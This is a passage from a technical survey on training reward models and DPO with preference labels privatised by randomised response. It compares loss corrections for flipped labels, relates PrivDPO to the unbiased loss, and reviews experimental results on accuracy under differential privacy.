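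Wu, Thareja and colleagues (2025), in *Offline and Online KL-Regularized RLHF under Differential Privacy*, derive the effective number of labels for the finished policy. They score a policy by its average reward minus a penalty for departing from the original language model, as developers usually do in practice. Their method fits a reward model to the randomised labels and then lowers its scores for answers that the data cover poorly, so that tuning does not chase rewards that are merely uncertain. The gap between the resulting policy and the best possible one is at most of order

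1/[(p − q)²N]

multiplied by terms for coverage, the complexity of the reward model and the range of rewards, the last of which again grows exponentially. Wu and colleagues state the interpretation directly. Compared with the non-private case, the effective sample size changes from N to (p − q)²N. They also prove a lower bound with (e^ε − 1)²N in the denominator, which agrees with the upper bound, as far as N and ε are concerned, when ε is at most 1. At larger ε, (e^ε − 1)² exceeds 1 and no longer works as a discount, whereas (p − q)² remains correct.

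At ε = 1, privacy multiplies this bound on the gap by 4.7 and the reward model's error by 2.2, and both factors correspond to the same loss of labels. With the penalty in place, the gap depends on the square of the reward model's error, and 2.2 squared is about 4.7. If the developer scores policies on reward alone, earlier bounds have a gap of order 1/[(p − q)√N], so the factor is 2.2 again. In each case, the panel's 36,000 labels give the same guarantee as about 7,700 true labels would.

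Weng, He and Zhou (2025), in *Improved Bounds for Private and Robust Alignment*, extend this beyond linear models. Their bound on lost reward is of order

[1/(p − q)] × √[log(M)/N]

where M is the number of candidate policies that training can choose between. For an infinite family, M becomes the number of policies needed to approximate every member of the family closely. The bound holds for a fixed dataset, and a similar one holds when the developer collects new comparisons during training, with the current model writing the answers. Collecting labels this way replaces the requirement that the original dataset cover good answers with a milder one. The same privacy factor appears in both cases, and Weng and colleagues prove it with more than one choice of training loss. Their constants still grow exponentially with the range of rewards.

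### How much of this applies to large neural networks?

The retained fractions apply to a neural reward model too, because they describe how much information a recorded label carries about the difference between two scores, whether a weighted sum or a network with billions of weights produced those scores. In either case, the recorded label for a close comparison at ε = 1 carries about a fifth as much information as the true label.

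The error formula √(d/N) does not carry over. Wu and colleagues built a reward model on a Llama model and adjusted all of its roughly one billion weights using 38,821 comparisons, close to the panel's 36,000. If d were a billion, √(d/N) would be about 160, and the model could not have learned anything even without privacy. Yet in their test the tuned chatbot improved as ε rose from 0.1 to 2, so the reward model was learning something from the randomised labels. They tested only three values of ε, which is too few to check whether the improvement followed (p − q)².

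A pre-trained network has presumably learned most of what it needs before it sees any preference labels, so it may have far fewer directions left to learn than it has weights. The bound from Weng and colleagues allows for this because it depends on log(M), not on the number of weights. But none of these papers estimates M for a real network, so we can't use the theory to tell which row of the table of labels per weight fits a neural reward model. It may resemble the row with 100 weights, where the error at ε = 1 is 6 points, or the row with 1,000, where it is 18 points.

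The bounds from Wu and colleagues and from Weng and colleagues also assume that some candidate model is exactly right. Weng and colleagues note that if none is, their bound gains an extra term for the best candidate's remaining error, which more labels would not reduce. Chua and colleagues avoid this assumption by comparing the trained model with the best available one, but their theorem requires a convex loss, which has no false minima where training could get stuck. Linear reward models meet this requirement, but neural networks generally do not.

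A large network can also memorise individual labels, including the flipped ones, which a linear model with far fewer weights than labels cannot do. The Fisher calculation measures how much information the labels contain, and a network that memorises the flips will use less of it. With a good training method, a neural reward model at ε = 1 might therefore match one trained on 7,700 true labels, but with a poor method it would do worse.

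## How should training correct for the deliberately flipped labels?

A developer can train on the randomised labels as if they were true, build the flips into the model's predictions, or reweight the loss so that the flips cancel on average. None of these recovers the information that randomised response removed, but the choice affects how large the score differences are, how much the training signal fluctuates and how easily a neural network overfits.

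The earlier pair of answers with a true reward difference of 1 serves as a test case. For that pair, 73% of true choices favour A, but at ε = 1 only 61% of recorded labels do. In the formulas below, z is the model's predicted reward difference, r_A − r_B.

### Training on the flipped labels as they are

The simplest option keeps the usual loss, −log σ(z) for a recorded A and −log σ(−z) for a recorded B. With unlimited labels for a pair, the model then learns the recorded share λ instead of the true share π:

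fitted z = log[λ/(1 − λ)], where λ = q + π(p − q)

Without correction, the fitted reward difference for the test pair is 0.43 instead of 1. Even if everyone preferred A, only a share p of the recorded labels would favour it, and the log-odds of p are ε. All fitted differences therefore lie between −ε and ε. At ε = 1, true differences of 3 and 5 become 0.89 and 0.98, which are hard to tell apart.

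The order of the two answers survives, because λ is above one half exactly when π is. In 2013 Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues, in *Learning with Noisy Labels*, proved a general version of this for classifiers. When both labels are equally likely to flip, the rule that makes the fewest errors on flipped labels also makes the fewest on true ones. For a reward model, the relation is

accuracy on recorded labels = q + (p − q) × accuracy on true labels

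A model with 70% reward accuracy thus scores about 59% on randomised labels at ε = 1. The developer can invert the formula to estimate a model's true accuracy without seeing any true labels. If the panel of 36 sets aside 3,600 of its 36,000 labels for this, the estimate has a standard error of about 1.8 points.

The answers are less certain to be ranked correctly when one set of scores has to fit many comparisons. Suppose three answers have true scores of 2, 1 and 0. At ε = 1, the recorded labels imply a difference of 0.43 between neighbouring answers and 0.74 between the best and the worst. But two differences of 0.43 add up to more than 0.74, so no three scores fit all the comparisons. The trained scores are therefore a compromise, which can put two nearly equal answers in the wrong order.

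The squeezed scores also affect chatbot tuning, which weighs the reward against a penalty for departing from the original model. Small reward differences are multiplied by p − q, or 0.46 at ε = 1, and the developer can offset that by reducing the penalty in the same proportion. Large differences shrink more, so no single change to the penalty can correct for differences of every size.

### A likelihood that includes the flips

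The developer knows p and q, so the model can predict the recorded label instead of the true one:

P(recorded A) = q + (p − q)σ(z)

Training then maximises the noise-aware likelihood, which is the probability of the recorded labels under this formula. At z = 1 and ε = 1, the formula gives 61%, which matches the test pair's recorded share, so training leaves correct scores unchanged on average. The loss is 0.50 for a recorded A and 0.93 for a recorded B.

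Each recorded label adds ε to the model's log-odds for the answer it names. Suppose ε = 1 and the model gives A log-odds of 1. If the recorded label is B, the true choice is equally likely to have been A or B. Corrected training therefore moves the prediction for A from 73% towards 50%, whereas the usual loss would move it towards 0%. If the model instead gives A log-odds of 5, a recorded B still leaves a 98% probability that the true choice was A, so the label has almost no effect.

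This protects a good model from flipped labels, but it also makes a confident mistake hard to undo, because the labels that contradict the mistake have little influence too. The loss is no longer convex, so training can get stuck. Chowdhury and colleagues guarantee the method only when ε exceeds R, the largest reward difference the model allows. At ε = 1, the guarantee covers only models in which no preference is stronger than 73–27. If R = 5, ε must exceed 5, and fewer than 1% of labels are then flipped.

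That threshold comes from the proof, which needs a strongly convex loss. Wu and colleagues use the same likelihood and prove their bound for every ε above zero. Instead of strong convexity, they assume that training finds the most probable reward function among all the candidates, which no one can guarantee for a neural network. A sensible precaution is to train first on the usual loss, which gets most of the ranking right, and then switch to the noise-aware one.

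Chowdhury and colleagues also object that randomisation shrinks the log-odds of the labels the model has to predict. The formula already accounts for this shrinkage. If the Bradley–Terry model is correct and the comparisons cover the features, the fitted rewards still converge to the true ones as labels accumulate.

### The unbiased loss

The third method corrects the loss itself. Write ℓ_A for the usual loss when the label is A, and ℓ_B for the usual loss when it is B. For a recorded A, the developer uses

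[p × ℓ_A − q × ℓ_B]/(p − q)

and for a recorded B, the same formula with A and B swapped. At ε = 1, this puts a weight of 1.58 on the recorded label and −0.58 on its opposite.

In the test pair at z = 1, ℓ_A is 0.31 and ℓ_B is 1.31. The corrected loss is −0.27 for a recorded A and 1.90 for a recorded B. If the annotator truly prefers A, the software records A 73% of the time and B 27% of the time, so the corrected loss averages 0.31, which is the loss on the true label. The same holds at every z, so the gradient is also correct on average.

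Natarajan and colleagues introduced this correction for classifiers, in a form that also handles unequal flip rates. They showed that the logistic loss, which reward models use, stays convex after the correction, unlike some other losses. Chowdhury and colleagues applied the method to reward models and obtained a guarantee for every ε above zero. Their version omits the division by p − q, which changes the size of the training steps but not the best-fitting model. *Provably Robust DPO* (Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan, 2024) applied the idea to DPO with noisy labels and reported better results than ordinary DPO. Nagarajan Natarajan is an author of all three papers.

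*Provably Robust DPO* also compares the method with label smoothing, a common heuristic that gives the opposite label a small positive weight. Smoothing reduces overconfidence, but it shrinks the scores further. The test pair's true difference is 1, and putting a weight of q on the opposite label would lower the fitted difference from 0.43 to 0.20.

The methods differ in how strongly one label moves the predicted difference, z. The table shows this push for the test pair at ε = 1, when z is already at its correct value of 1. A positive number means the label raises z.

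| Training loss | Recorded A | Recorded B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual loss | +0.27 | −0.73 | −0.12 |
| Noise-aware likelihood | +0.15 | −0.23 | 0 |
| Unbiased loss | +0.85 | −1.31 | 0 |

The usual loss lowers a prediction that was already right. Both corrections leave it unchanged on average, but the unbiased loss makes much larger updates in both directions. Its gradients for the two possible labels differ by 2.16, compared with 1 for the usual loss, so the random flips add 4.7 times as much variance to each training step.

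### Why negative weights invite overfitting

The difference between ℓ_B and ℓ_A is exactly z, so the unbiased loss for a recorded A simplifies to

−log σ(z) − z/(e^ε − 1)

The second term has no lower limit. Under the usual loss, a label's gradient with respect to z shrinks toward zero as the model's prediction approaches the label. Under the unbiased loss at ε = 1, the gradient's magnitude never falls below 0.58, however large z becomes. A neural network that can memorise individual labels can therefore keep lowering its training loss by making its predictions more extreme, including on the 27% of labels that were flipped.

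With plenty of labels per weight, the opposing pushes balance and the loss has a proper minimum, but with few labels it may have none. For example, if 27 of 36 recorded labels on a single pair favour A at ε = 1, the poll formula gives 104% as A's true share. No finite z corresponds to that share, so training on this pair alone would keep increasing z indefinitely. Chowdhury and colleagues prevent this by limiting the length of the weight vector. A developer with a neural network can penalise large weights or stop training early, using the accuracy formula on held-out randomised labels to decide when to stop.

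The unbiased loss also uses the labels less efficiently than the noise-aware likelihood. In the earlier mixture at ε = 1, half of the panel's 36,000 comparisons are 50–50 and half are 90–10. By the large-sample approximation, this dataset is equivalent to about 6,500 true labels with the noise-aware likelihood and about 5,600 with the unbiased loss. The noise-aware likelihood does better because it gives less weight to the clear-cut comparisons, where a recorded label is least informative.

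If all the comparisons are close and labels are plentiful, the choice of loss hardly affects reward accuracy. The unbiased loss then gives approximately the same scores as uncorrected training, multiplied by the constant 1/(p − q), which doesn't change their ranking.

### DPO and PrivDPO

The same corrections work for direct preference optimisation, because DPO also fits a reward difference to the labels. It computes the reward from the language model itself, by how much more probable an answer has become since tuning began:

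implicit reward = β × log[current probability/original probability] + a term that depends only on the prompt

The number β sets the strength of the penalty for departing from the original model. The prompt term cancels when two answers to the same prompt are compared, which leaves

z = β × (log change in A's probability − log change in B's probability)

DPO then applies the usual loss, −log σ(z), and adjusts the language model directly. With β = 0.1, a common setting, z reaches 1 when the odds of writing A rather than B have risen by a factor of e¹⁰, about 22,000. Small changes in the probability of each word can produce a factor this large, because an answer's probability is the product of its words' probabilities.

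PrivDPO, the method of Jiang and colleagues, relies on the fact that reversing a preference changes DPO's gradient only along one line. The prompt and the two answers determine that line, so the label affects only how far, and in which direction, the step moves along it. PrivDPO therefore randomises a single number for each comparison. Let c = 1/(e^ε − 1), which is 0.58 at ε = 1. For an annotator who chose A, one training step works as follows:

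1. Compute ψ = 1 − σ(z), the probability the model currently gives to the rejected answer. In ordinary DPO, this is the size of the push towards A. At z = 1 it is 0.27.
2. With probability p, replace ψ with ψ + c. Otherwise, replace it with ψ − 1 − c. In the example, the new value is 0.85 or −1.31.
3. Multiply the comparison's loss by the new value divided by the old one, here 3.16 or −4.88, and treat this multiplier as a constant when computing the gradient.
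4. Average the gradients over the batch and update the model.

Scaling the loss has the same effect as changing the gradient directly, but it avoids handling each comparison's gradient separately. For a model with 32 billion parameters, a single gradient can take up more than 100 gigabytes.

The values 0.85 and −1.31 already appear in the table, in the row for the unbiased loss. This is no coincidence. Suppose the annotator's software applies randomised response to the same true choice of A, and the developer trains with the unbiased loss. The usual loss pushes z up by ψ for a label of A and down by 1 − ψ for a label of B. The unbiased loss therefore gives:

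- with probability p, a recorded A and a push of [pψ + q(1 − ψ)]/(p − q) = ψ + q/(p − q) = ψ + c
- with probability q, a recorded B and a push of [−p(1 − ψ) − qψ]/(p − q) = ψ − p/(p − q) = ψ − 1 − c

The last steps use q/(p − q) = 1/(e^ε − 1) = c and p/(p − q) = 1 + c. The values and their probabilities match PrivDPO's exactly, so the two procedures produce the same distribution of trained models over a single pass through the data.

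Jiang and colleagues correctly show that flipping labels and then running standard DPO gives biased gradients. The average push is ψ − q instead of ψ, and larger batches do not remove the error. They also argue that simple post-processing of the flipped labels cannot remove the bias, and that removing it "requires exploiting the DPO-specific scalar structure". The algebra contradicts this second claim, because the unbiased loss needs only the recorded label, the model's prediction and ε, so it is post-processing of a flipped label. In their experiments, comparing PrivDPO with randomised response amounts to comparing corrected with uncorrected training on the same kind of noise.

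The equivalence is useful to a panel that does not trust the developer. As published, PrivDPO uses the true label during training, so it protects annotators only from people who see the resulting models. With the unbiased loss, annotators can flip their own labels, and the developer gets the same training behaviour without seeing the true ones. The unbiased correction also works with any loss on a binary label, including the loss for an ordinary reward model. By contrast, Jiang and colleagues note that their analysis depends on the exact DPO loss and does not carry over directly to variants such as IPO and SimPO.

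Local flipping also prevents a privacy leak before DPO. Developers often first fine-tune the language model on the preferred answers, which reveals the true choices unless they take precautions. Jiang and colleagues avoid this by fine-tuning equally on both answers. A developer who has only randomised labels can fine-tune on the answers labelled as preferred or on both answers without weakening the privacy guarantee.

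### Flip once, then reuse

Training often takes several passes through a dataset. Wu and colleagues, for example, fine-tuned their reward model for five full passes (epochs). A developer who stores randomised labels can train on them repeatedly with no further loss of privacy.

PrivDPO, by contrast, adds fresh noise in every epoch, which uses the privacy budget again each time. Five epochs at ε = 1 would use a total budget of 5, enough to take an observer from even odds to 99% certainty. Jiang and colleagues avoid this by training for one epoch.

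A developer could instead split a total budget of 1 into five epochs at ε = 0.2, with fresh flips in each. The errors would partly cancel across epochs, but each epoch is so noisy that the averaged training signal would still have 5.4 times the flip variance of one stored label at ε = 1. Storing PrivDPO's first random outcome for each comparison would avoid this and, by the equivalence above, would amount to storing a flipped label. But the network would then train on the same wrong labels in every epoch, which gives it more chances to memorise them.

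### Can a first model repair later labels?

In *PROPS*, Teku, Tian and colleagues (2025) try to improve the labels before using them. In the two-stage version of their method, the developer randomises all the labels, divides the data in half, and trains an initial model on the first half with DPO. That model predicts a label for every comparison in the second half. The developer combines each prediction with the randomised human label to make one new label, and continues training the initial model on the new labels.

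To combine them, the developer needs each source's error rate. The flip rate q is known. The model's error rate, g, follows from how often its predictions disagree with the randomised labels:

disagreement rate = g(1 − q) + q(1 − g), so g = (disagreement rate − q)/(1 − 2q)

At ε = 1, a 43% disagreement rate between the initial model's predictions and the randomised labels implies that the model is wrong about 35% of the time. The method then chooses the label that makes the observed prediction and randomised label most probable. It weights the randomised label by log[(1 − q)/q], which equals ε, and the prediction by log[(1 − g)/g], where q is the probability that a label was flipped and g is the model's error rate. This uses no additional privacy budget, because the initial model was trained only on randomised labels and its predictions need only the prompts and answers.

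The calculation assumes that the model's mistakes are independent of the random flips, which is reasonable because the initial model wasn't trained on the second half's labels. It also assumes that the model is equally likely to be wrong on every comparison, but a reward model presumably makes more mistakes on close comparisons than on clear-cut ones. Teku and colleagues checked their estimates of g against the true labels and found only small gaps, but that check tests only the average rate, not whether the rate is the same across comparisons.

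With only two sources and constant error rates, the label stays as it is when the sources agree and otherwise comes from the source with the lower error rate. The new label is therefore always the randomised label or always the model's prediction, depending on which is more accurate overall.

At ε = 1, PROPS replaces a randomised label with the initial model's prediction only if the model's accuracy exceeds 73%. On one dialogue dataset, Jiang and colleagues got 62.5% to 66.2% from ordinary DPO without privacy. With a model that accurate, PROPS would leave every label unchanged at ε = 1, which is the same as training without correction. The threshold drops to 62% at ε = 0.5 and 52.5% at ε = 0.1, so the method is more likely to make a difference when privacy is strict.

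When the prediction wins, the second stage trains the model on its own predictions. For the panel of 36, the model learned those predictions from the 18,000 labels in the first half. The developer uses the other 18,000 only to estimate g and discards their information about individual comparisons. If the comparisons are close and ε = 1, the final model is trained on the equivalent of about 3,800 true labels instead of 7,700.

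Teku and colleagues' error bound is more favourable. It replaces the flip rate q with the smaller of q and g, which treats the model's mistakes as fresh random flips. Random flips tend to cancel across comparisons, but a model that scores polite answers too low will do so throughout the second half, and further training on its predictions reinforces the error.

They nevertheless report that PROPS usually beats uncorrected randomised response. One possible reason is that a second round of training on consistent labels enlarges the score differences that the flips had shrunk. The unbiased loss and the noise-aware likelihood also restore those differences, and use all 36,000 labels. Jiang and colleagues separately object that the PROPS pipeline fine-tunes on part of the data without privacy before the first stage. To get the stated guarantee, a panel would have to remove that step or run it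 on randomised labels.

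## What have experiments with privatised preference labels found?

Four studies are directly relevant because each used a privacy mechanism that randomised preference labels under a per-label guarantee. Only one trained a separate reward model, and none recruited a small panel of annotators.

| Study | Training labels | Model size (parameters) | ε | What the mechanism randomised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
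| Jiang and colleagues | 161,000, 92,000 and 64,000 | 2.8 to 32 billion | 0.5 to 2 | Each label's effect on training |
| Wu and colleagues | 38,821 | 1 billion | 0.1, 0.5 and 2 | Each label |
| Teku and colleagues | About 750 to 2,000 | 0.4 to 1 billion | 0.1 to 2 | Each label |
| Qi and colleagues | 1,500 | 8 and 9 billion | Up to 32 | An answer aggregated over many people |

### Reward accuracy on large datasets

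Jiang and colleagues tested PrivDPO on three public datasets. Anthropic-HH has 161,000 comparisons of chatbot replies, TL;DR has 92,000 comparisons of summaries, and UltraFeedback has 64,000 comparisons whose labels come from an AI model. They tuned three models of about three billion parameters, making one pass through each dataset.

Their reward accuracy is measured with DPO's implicit reward. A held-out comparison counts as correct if tuning raised the probability of the preferred answer by a larger factor than that of the rejected one. "Flipping" in the table means randomised response followed by ordinary DPO, with no correction.

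| Dataset | Model | Flipping, ε = 0.5 | PrivDPO, ε = 0.5 | Flipping, ε = 1 | PrivDPO, ε = 1 | No privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic-HH | Pythia-2.8B | 54.6% | 56.9% | 58.8% | 59.8% | 62.5% |
| | Qwen2.5-3B | 58.6% | 59.4% | 60.3% | 63.6% | 64.8% |
| | Llama3.2-3B | 59.0% | 61.1% | 62.7% | 64.9% | 66.2% |
| TL;DR | Pythia-2.8B | 59.2% | 61.6% | 61.3% | 62.3% | 62.5% |
| | Qwen2.5-3B | 63.8% | 65.7% | 66.2% | 67.1% | 67.5% |
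| | Llama3.2-3B | 64.9% | 67.7% | 66.8% | 68.9% | 70.1% |
| UltraFeedback | Pythia-2.8B | 58.7% | 62.8% | 64.5% | 65.8% | 66.0% |
| | Qwen2.5-3B | 67.4% | 68.2% | 70.4% | 70.8% | 71.8% |
| | Llama3.2-3B | 65.9% | 67.3% | 68.2% | 68.8% | 71.5% |

At ε = 1, PrivDPO scored 1.2 points lower on average than DPO without privacy, and uncorrected flipping scored 2.6 points lower. At ε = 0.5, the average gaps were 3.6 and 5.6 points. Because each run made only one pass over the data, a developer who trained on locally flipped labels with the unbiased loss should get the same results as PrivDPO.

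Each figure comes from a single random seed. In preliminary repeats, reward accuracy had a standard deviation of about one point, so a gap like 70.4% against 70.8% means little. But PrivDPO beat uncorrected flipping in all 18 comparisons, so the direction of the difference is fairly certain. The size of the loss compared with non-private training is less certain, because the non-private models were first fine-tuned on the preferred answers alone and the private ones on both answers, which may explain some of the gap.

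These datasets are larger than the panel's, but strict privacy makes their labels much less informative. If all comparisons were close, the labels at ε = 0.5 would be as informative as about 9,700 true labels on Anthropic-HH, 5,500 on TL;DR and 3,800 on UltraFeedback. By the same rule, the panel's 36,000 labels at ε = 1 are as informative as about 7,700 true labels. The ε = 0.5 runs are therefore the nearest large-scale evidence for the panel at ε = 1. In those runs, PrivDPO lost 5.1 to 5.6 points on Anthropic-HH, 0.9 to 2.4 on TL;DR and 3.2 to 4.2 on UltraFeedback.

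The effective number of labels doesn't explain the differences between datasets, since Anthropic-HH lost the most despite having the most effective labels. The comparison with the panel is also only approximate, because a model's progress depends on the number of training updates. With the batches of 64 comparisons used in these experiments, one pass through 36,000 labels gives about 560 updates, compared with 1,000 for UltraFeedback and 2,500 for Anthropic-HH.

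Within a dataset, the noise per label seems to determine accuracy. Jiang and colleagues also tried replacing PrivDPO's randomisation with an older mechanism by Duchi and colleagues, which can hide any number in a range and so adds more noise than a two-way choice needs. At the start of training, the older mechanism at ε = 1 adds a variance of 4.4 to each label's effect on the model, close to the 3.9 that PrivDPO adds at ε = 0.5. The two reach similar accuracy at these settings, as expected if noise is what matters, and differ by at most 0.6 points across the nine combinations of model and dataset.

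The researchers also tested DP-SGD, a standard method that adds noise to the whole gradient to protect the prompt and answers as well as the choice. On Anthropic-HH with Qwen2.5-3B, it reached only 55%, even with a far weaker privacy guarantee (ε = 16), and training took six times as long as ordinary DPO.

### Why does uncorrected flipping do worse than theory suggests?

When labels are plentiful and comparisons are close, uncorrected training should rank answers almost as well as corrected training. In these experiments it did worse, on average by 1.4 points at ε = 1 and 2.1 points at ε = 0.5. Jiang and colleagues attribute the gap to biased gradients, but that bias mainly shrinks the answers' scores and hardly affects their ranking.

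A plausible explanation, which none of the experiments tested, is that the uncorrected models learned more slowly and had not finished learning after one pass. At the start of training, a true label pushes the predicted reward difference towards the annotator's choice with a strength of 0.5. An uncorrected privatised label does so with an average strength of 0.5 × (p − q), which is 0.23 at ε = 1 and 0.12 at ε = 0.5. PrivDPO restores the average to 0.5. All the runs used the learning rate from the original DPO paper, and the researchers did not tune it for any method.

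The reward margins fit this account. The reward margin is the average difference in implicit reward between the preferred and rejected answers on held-out comparisons. For Qwen2.5-3B on Anthropic-HH at ε = 1, it was 0.109 with uncorrected flipping, 0.316 with PrivDPO and 0.393 without privacy. If learning speed is proportional to p − q, the margin with uncorrected flipping should be about 0.24 times PrivDPO's at ε = 0.5 and 0.46 times at ε = 1. Across the nine combinations, the actual ratios were 0.22 to 0.28 at ε = 0.5 and 0.34 to 0.45 at ε = 1.

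Slow learning may not be the cause, for two reasons. Uncorrected training also shrinks the final scores by roughly p − q, so a small margin doesn't prove that a run stopped early. And the AdamW optimiser divides each update by the recent size of the gradients, which should cancel much of a constant difference in speed. A rerun with a higher learning rate or more passes would help test this, and it would use no extra privacy budget if it reused stored flipped labels. If slow learning is the cause, a developer could recover some of the lost accuracy by tuning alone.

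### Larger models and the quality of their answers

PrivDPO's results improved with model size. On Anthropic-HH at ε = 0.5, Jiang and colleagues compared four sizes of Qwen2.5:

| Parameters | Uncorrected flipping | PrivDPO |
|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 58.6% | 59.4% |
| 7 billion | 58.9% | 63.2% |
| 14 billion | 59.1% | 65.6% |
| 32 billion | 55.5% | 65.2% |

The 14-billion-parameter model trained with PrivDPO was slightly more accurate than the 3-billion-parameter model trained without privacy, at 64.8%. A developer with few labels might therefore offset some of the effect of privacy noise by starting from a larger model. The table doesn't show how much privacy reduces large models' performance, because it has no non-private results for them. Slow learning doesn't fully explain the result for the uncorrected 32-billion-parameter model, whose reward margin was 0.16 times PrivDPO's rather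 than the predicted 0.24.

The researchers then had GPT-4.1 compare the tuned models' answers, again at ε = 0.5. PrivDPO's answers won 55% to 79% of comparisons against uncorrected flipping, 61% to 86% against the model before preference tuning, and 40% to 50% against DPO without privacy.

Privatising the labels sometimes hurt a model's written answers less than its reward accuracy. Qwen2.5-3B lost 5.4 points of reward accuracy on Anthropic-HH, but its answers won 48.7% of comparisons with the non-private model's. This is mildly encouraging for a developer who wants a generally helpful chatbot, but less so for one who wants to capture the views of particular annotators, because GPT-4.1 judged the answers on general qualities such as helpfulness and harmlessness.

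### The one study with a separate reward model

Wu and colleagues' experiment is the closest to the panel's task. They flipped 38,821 labels from the helpfulness part of Anthropic's dataset, trained a reward model on them with the noise-aware likelihood, and used it to tune a one-billion-parameter Llama model with PPO.

| Model | ε | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Before preference tuning | – | 53.8% |
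| Tuned with the private reward model | 0.1 | 53.0% |
| Tuned with the private reward model | 0.5 | 55.4% |
| Tuned with the private reward model | 2 | 60.7% |
| Ordinary DPO | No privacy | 70.4% |

At ε = 0.1, the labels are equivalent to fewer than 100 true ones, and tuning produced no measurable improvement. At ε = 0.5, they are equivalent to about 2,300. The model improved on the starting model by 1.6 points, which could be chance, because each win rate has a standard error of about one point if the win rates cover all 2,313 held-out comparisons. At ε = 2, the labels are equivalent to about 22,500 true ones, and the improvement is clear. The panel at ε = 1, with the equivalent of 7,700 true labels, falls between the cases at ε = 0.5 and ε = 2.

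The gap between 60.7% and 70.4% is hard to interpret. Wu and colleagues suggest that the flipped labels and their method's deliberately cautious scores both held the private model back, but they did not run the same method on true labels, so the two effects can't be separated. The PPO stage was also short, at 500 rounds of 16 answers, each limited to 64 tokens (word fragments). The flips alone probably don't account for the gap, since more than half of the label information remains at ε = 2.

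The study doesn't report the reward model's accuracy on held-out comparisons, the number a developer would most want. It reports training losses that improve as ε rises, but these are from the PPO stage.

The chatbot may also leak the annotators' true choices. Before using the private reward model, the researchers fine-tuned the chatbot on 38,821 preferred answers. The matching count suggests that these answers came from the same comparisons. If so, the chatbot learned from the true choices, and the stated guarantee doesn't cover it. The reward model isn't affected because it started from the public Llama model.

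### Training on about a thousand comparisons

Teku and colleagues used much smaller datasets. To compare PROPS with uncorrected flipping, they trained on about 750 comparisons from a dataset designed to encourage truthfulness and 2,000 from AlpacaEval, a set of general instructions. The models were Pythia-1B and two sizes of GPT-2, all small and old by current standards. GPT-4 scored the models' answers to 100 test prompts.

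Their most useful result for a small panel comes from a check on PROPS's first model, trained without correction on half of the flipped labels. The researchers measured how often its predictions for the other half disagreed with the true labels:

| ε | Labels flipped | First model's error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.7% | 26.8% |
| 2 | 11.9% | 36.2% |
| 1 | 26.9% | 36.6% |
| 0.5 | 37.8% | 40.2% |
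| 0.1 | 47.5% | 41.3% |

At ε = 5, almost every label is left unflipped, and the model was right 73% of the time. At ε = 1 it was right 63% of the time, about 10 points lower. On the large datasets, uncorrected flipping at ε = 1 never lowered accuracy by more than 4.5 points. The same ε seems to reduce accuracy more when labels are scarce, as the theory predicts. The paper doesn't specify which model and dataset these rates describe. With at most 1,000 comparisons in the half used for testing, each rate has a standard error of at least 1.5 points, too small to explain a 10-point drop.

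In the last row, where ε = 0.1, the model still predicted 59% of choices correctly, although even 1,000 labels at that setting would carry only about as much information as two or three true ones. Most of its advantage over guessing presumably came from earlier training. A developer should therefore compare a private reward model with one trained on no preference labels, to measure how much the annotators' labels contributed.

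The error rates also make it unclear why PROPS beat uncorrected flipping. In this table, the first model makes fewer errors than the flips only at ε = 0.1, so PROPS would leave the labels unchanged at every higher ε. Yet its largest wins came at ε = 0.5 and ε = 1, where it won or tied 86% and 84% of comparisons on AlpacaEval using GPT-2 Medium. Unless the first model was much more accurate in those runs, better labels cannot explain these wins. The two-stage training schedule may explain them instead, and a developer could use such a schedule without PROPS.

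The win-or-tie rates make PROPS look slightly better than it is, because they count ties in its favour. When Teku and colleagues compared two-stage and three-stage versions of PROPS, 9% to 18% of comparisons were ties. If 10% are ties, two equally good methods would each score 55%. PROPS exceeded that in 17 of 24 combinations of model, dataset and ε, and fell below 50% in three. The study doesn't compare either method with training on true labels, so it can't show how much flipping labels reduces the quality of the answers.

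Dividing a small dataset further did not help when privacy was strict. At ε = 1, the two-stage version won 57% of comparisons with the three-stage version and lost 33%. At ε = 2, the three-stage version was slightly ahead, but the results varied too much between trials to establish a difference.

### Survey answers

Qi and colleagues trained models to predict answers to the World Values Survey. They had a language model reword each of 94 questions 20 times, then used 1,500 of the resulting examples for training and the other 380 for testing. The label for each question was the median answer of a group of respondents. Their version of randomised response either keeps this label or replaces it with one of the other options, chosen uniformly at random.

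Without privacy, Qwen3.5-9B had an average error of 0.092, measured as a share of the answer scale. With randomised response, the error fell quickly as ε rose towards 10 and then levelled off near the non-private result. On a four-option question, randomised response changes 52% of labels at ε = 1, 5% at ε = 4 and fewer than one label in the training set at ε = 9. The labels were therefore almost unaltered where the error levelled off.

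On Qwen, the best error with randomised response was 0.089, at ε = 16, slightly lower than the error without privacy. On Llama-3.1-8B, randomised response also did better than the non-private baseline at its best setting. The researchers suggest that a little noise may help a model generalise, or that the results are due to using a single random seed. Randomised response adds almost no noise at ε = 16, so chance is the better explanation for the Qwen result. Each point on the curve also shows the best of up to five epochs, which favours the settings whose results vary most.

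This dataset is much closer in size to a small panel's than Anthropic-HH is, but it is a poor model of such a panel. The randomisation applies a single flip to the whole group's aggregated answer, so someone must first collect every respondent's true answer. A panel whose members flip their own labels adds noise to each person's answers before anyone collects them.

The 1,500 examples also contain only 75 separate survey questions, each reworded 20 times. As Qi and colleagues describe the procedure, each rewording gets its own random draw. At ε = 1, a four-option label stays unchanged 48% of the time, but the true answer is the most common label across a question's 20 copies about nine times in ten. The repetition makes learning easier but weakens the privacy guarantee, because 20 copies at ε = 1 use a total privacy budget of 20 on one aggregated answer.

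A second experiment used GlobalOpinionQA, which records how people in different countries answered multiple-choice questions. The researchers fine-tuned a model on answers sampled for each question, so the random changes applied to something closer to individual opinions. They scored how closely the model's distribution of answers matched the human distribution, where 1 means identical.

| Model | Similarity to human answers |
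|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 0.686 |
| Randomised response, ε = 1 | 0.748 |
| Randomised response, ε = 5 | 0.836 |
| Randomised response, ε = 10 | 0.846 |
| Randomised response, ε = 20 | 0.843 |
| No privacy | 0.843 |

Private training achieved about 40% of the possible improvement at ε = 1 and 96% at ε = 5. Correcting for the random replacement of labels might improve the ε = 1 result, since replacement moves every answer's share towards an equal split. On a four-option question at ε = 1, an option that 58% of people choose would make up only 35% of the recorded labels. Models trained with strict privacy also gave more varied answers, which the researchers present as a benefit, but this is at least partly a side effect of the labels being more evenly spread.

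### What no study varied

Each study used every dataset at a fixed size, so none measured how accuracy changes with fewer labels at the same ε. The comparison above between small and large datasets relies on different models and tasks. No study compared the unbiased loss with the noise-aware likelihood on the same flipped labels, although theory predicts a difference.

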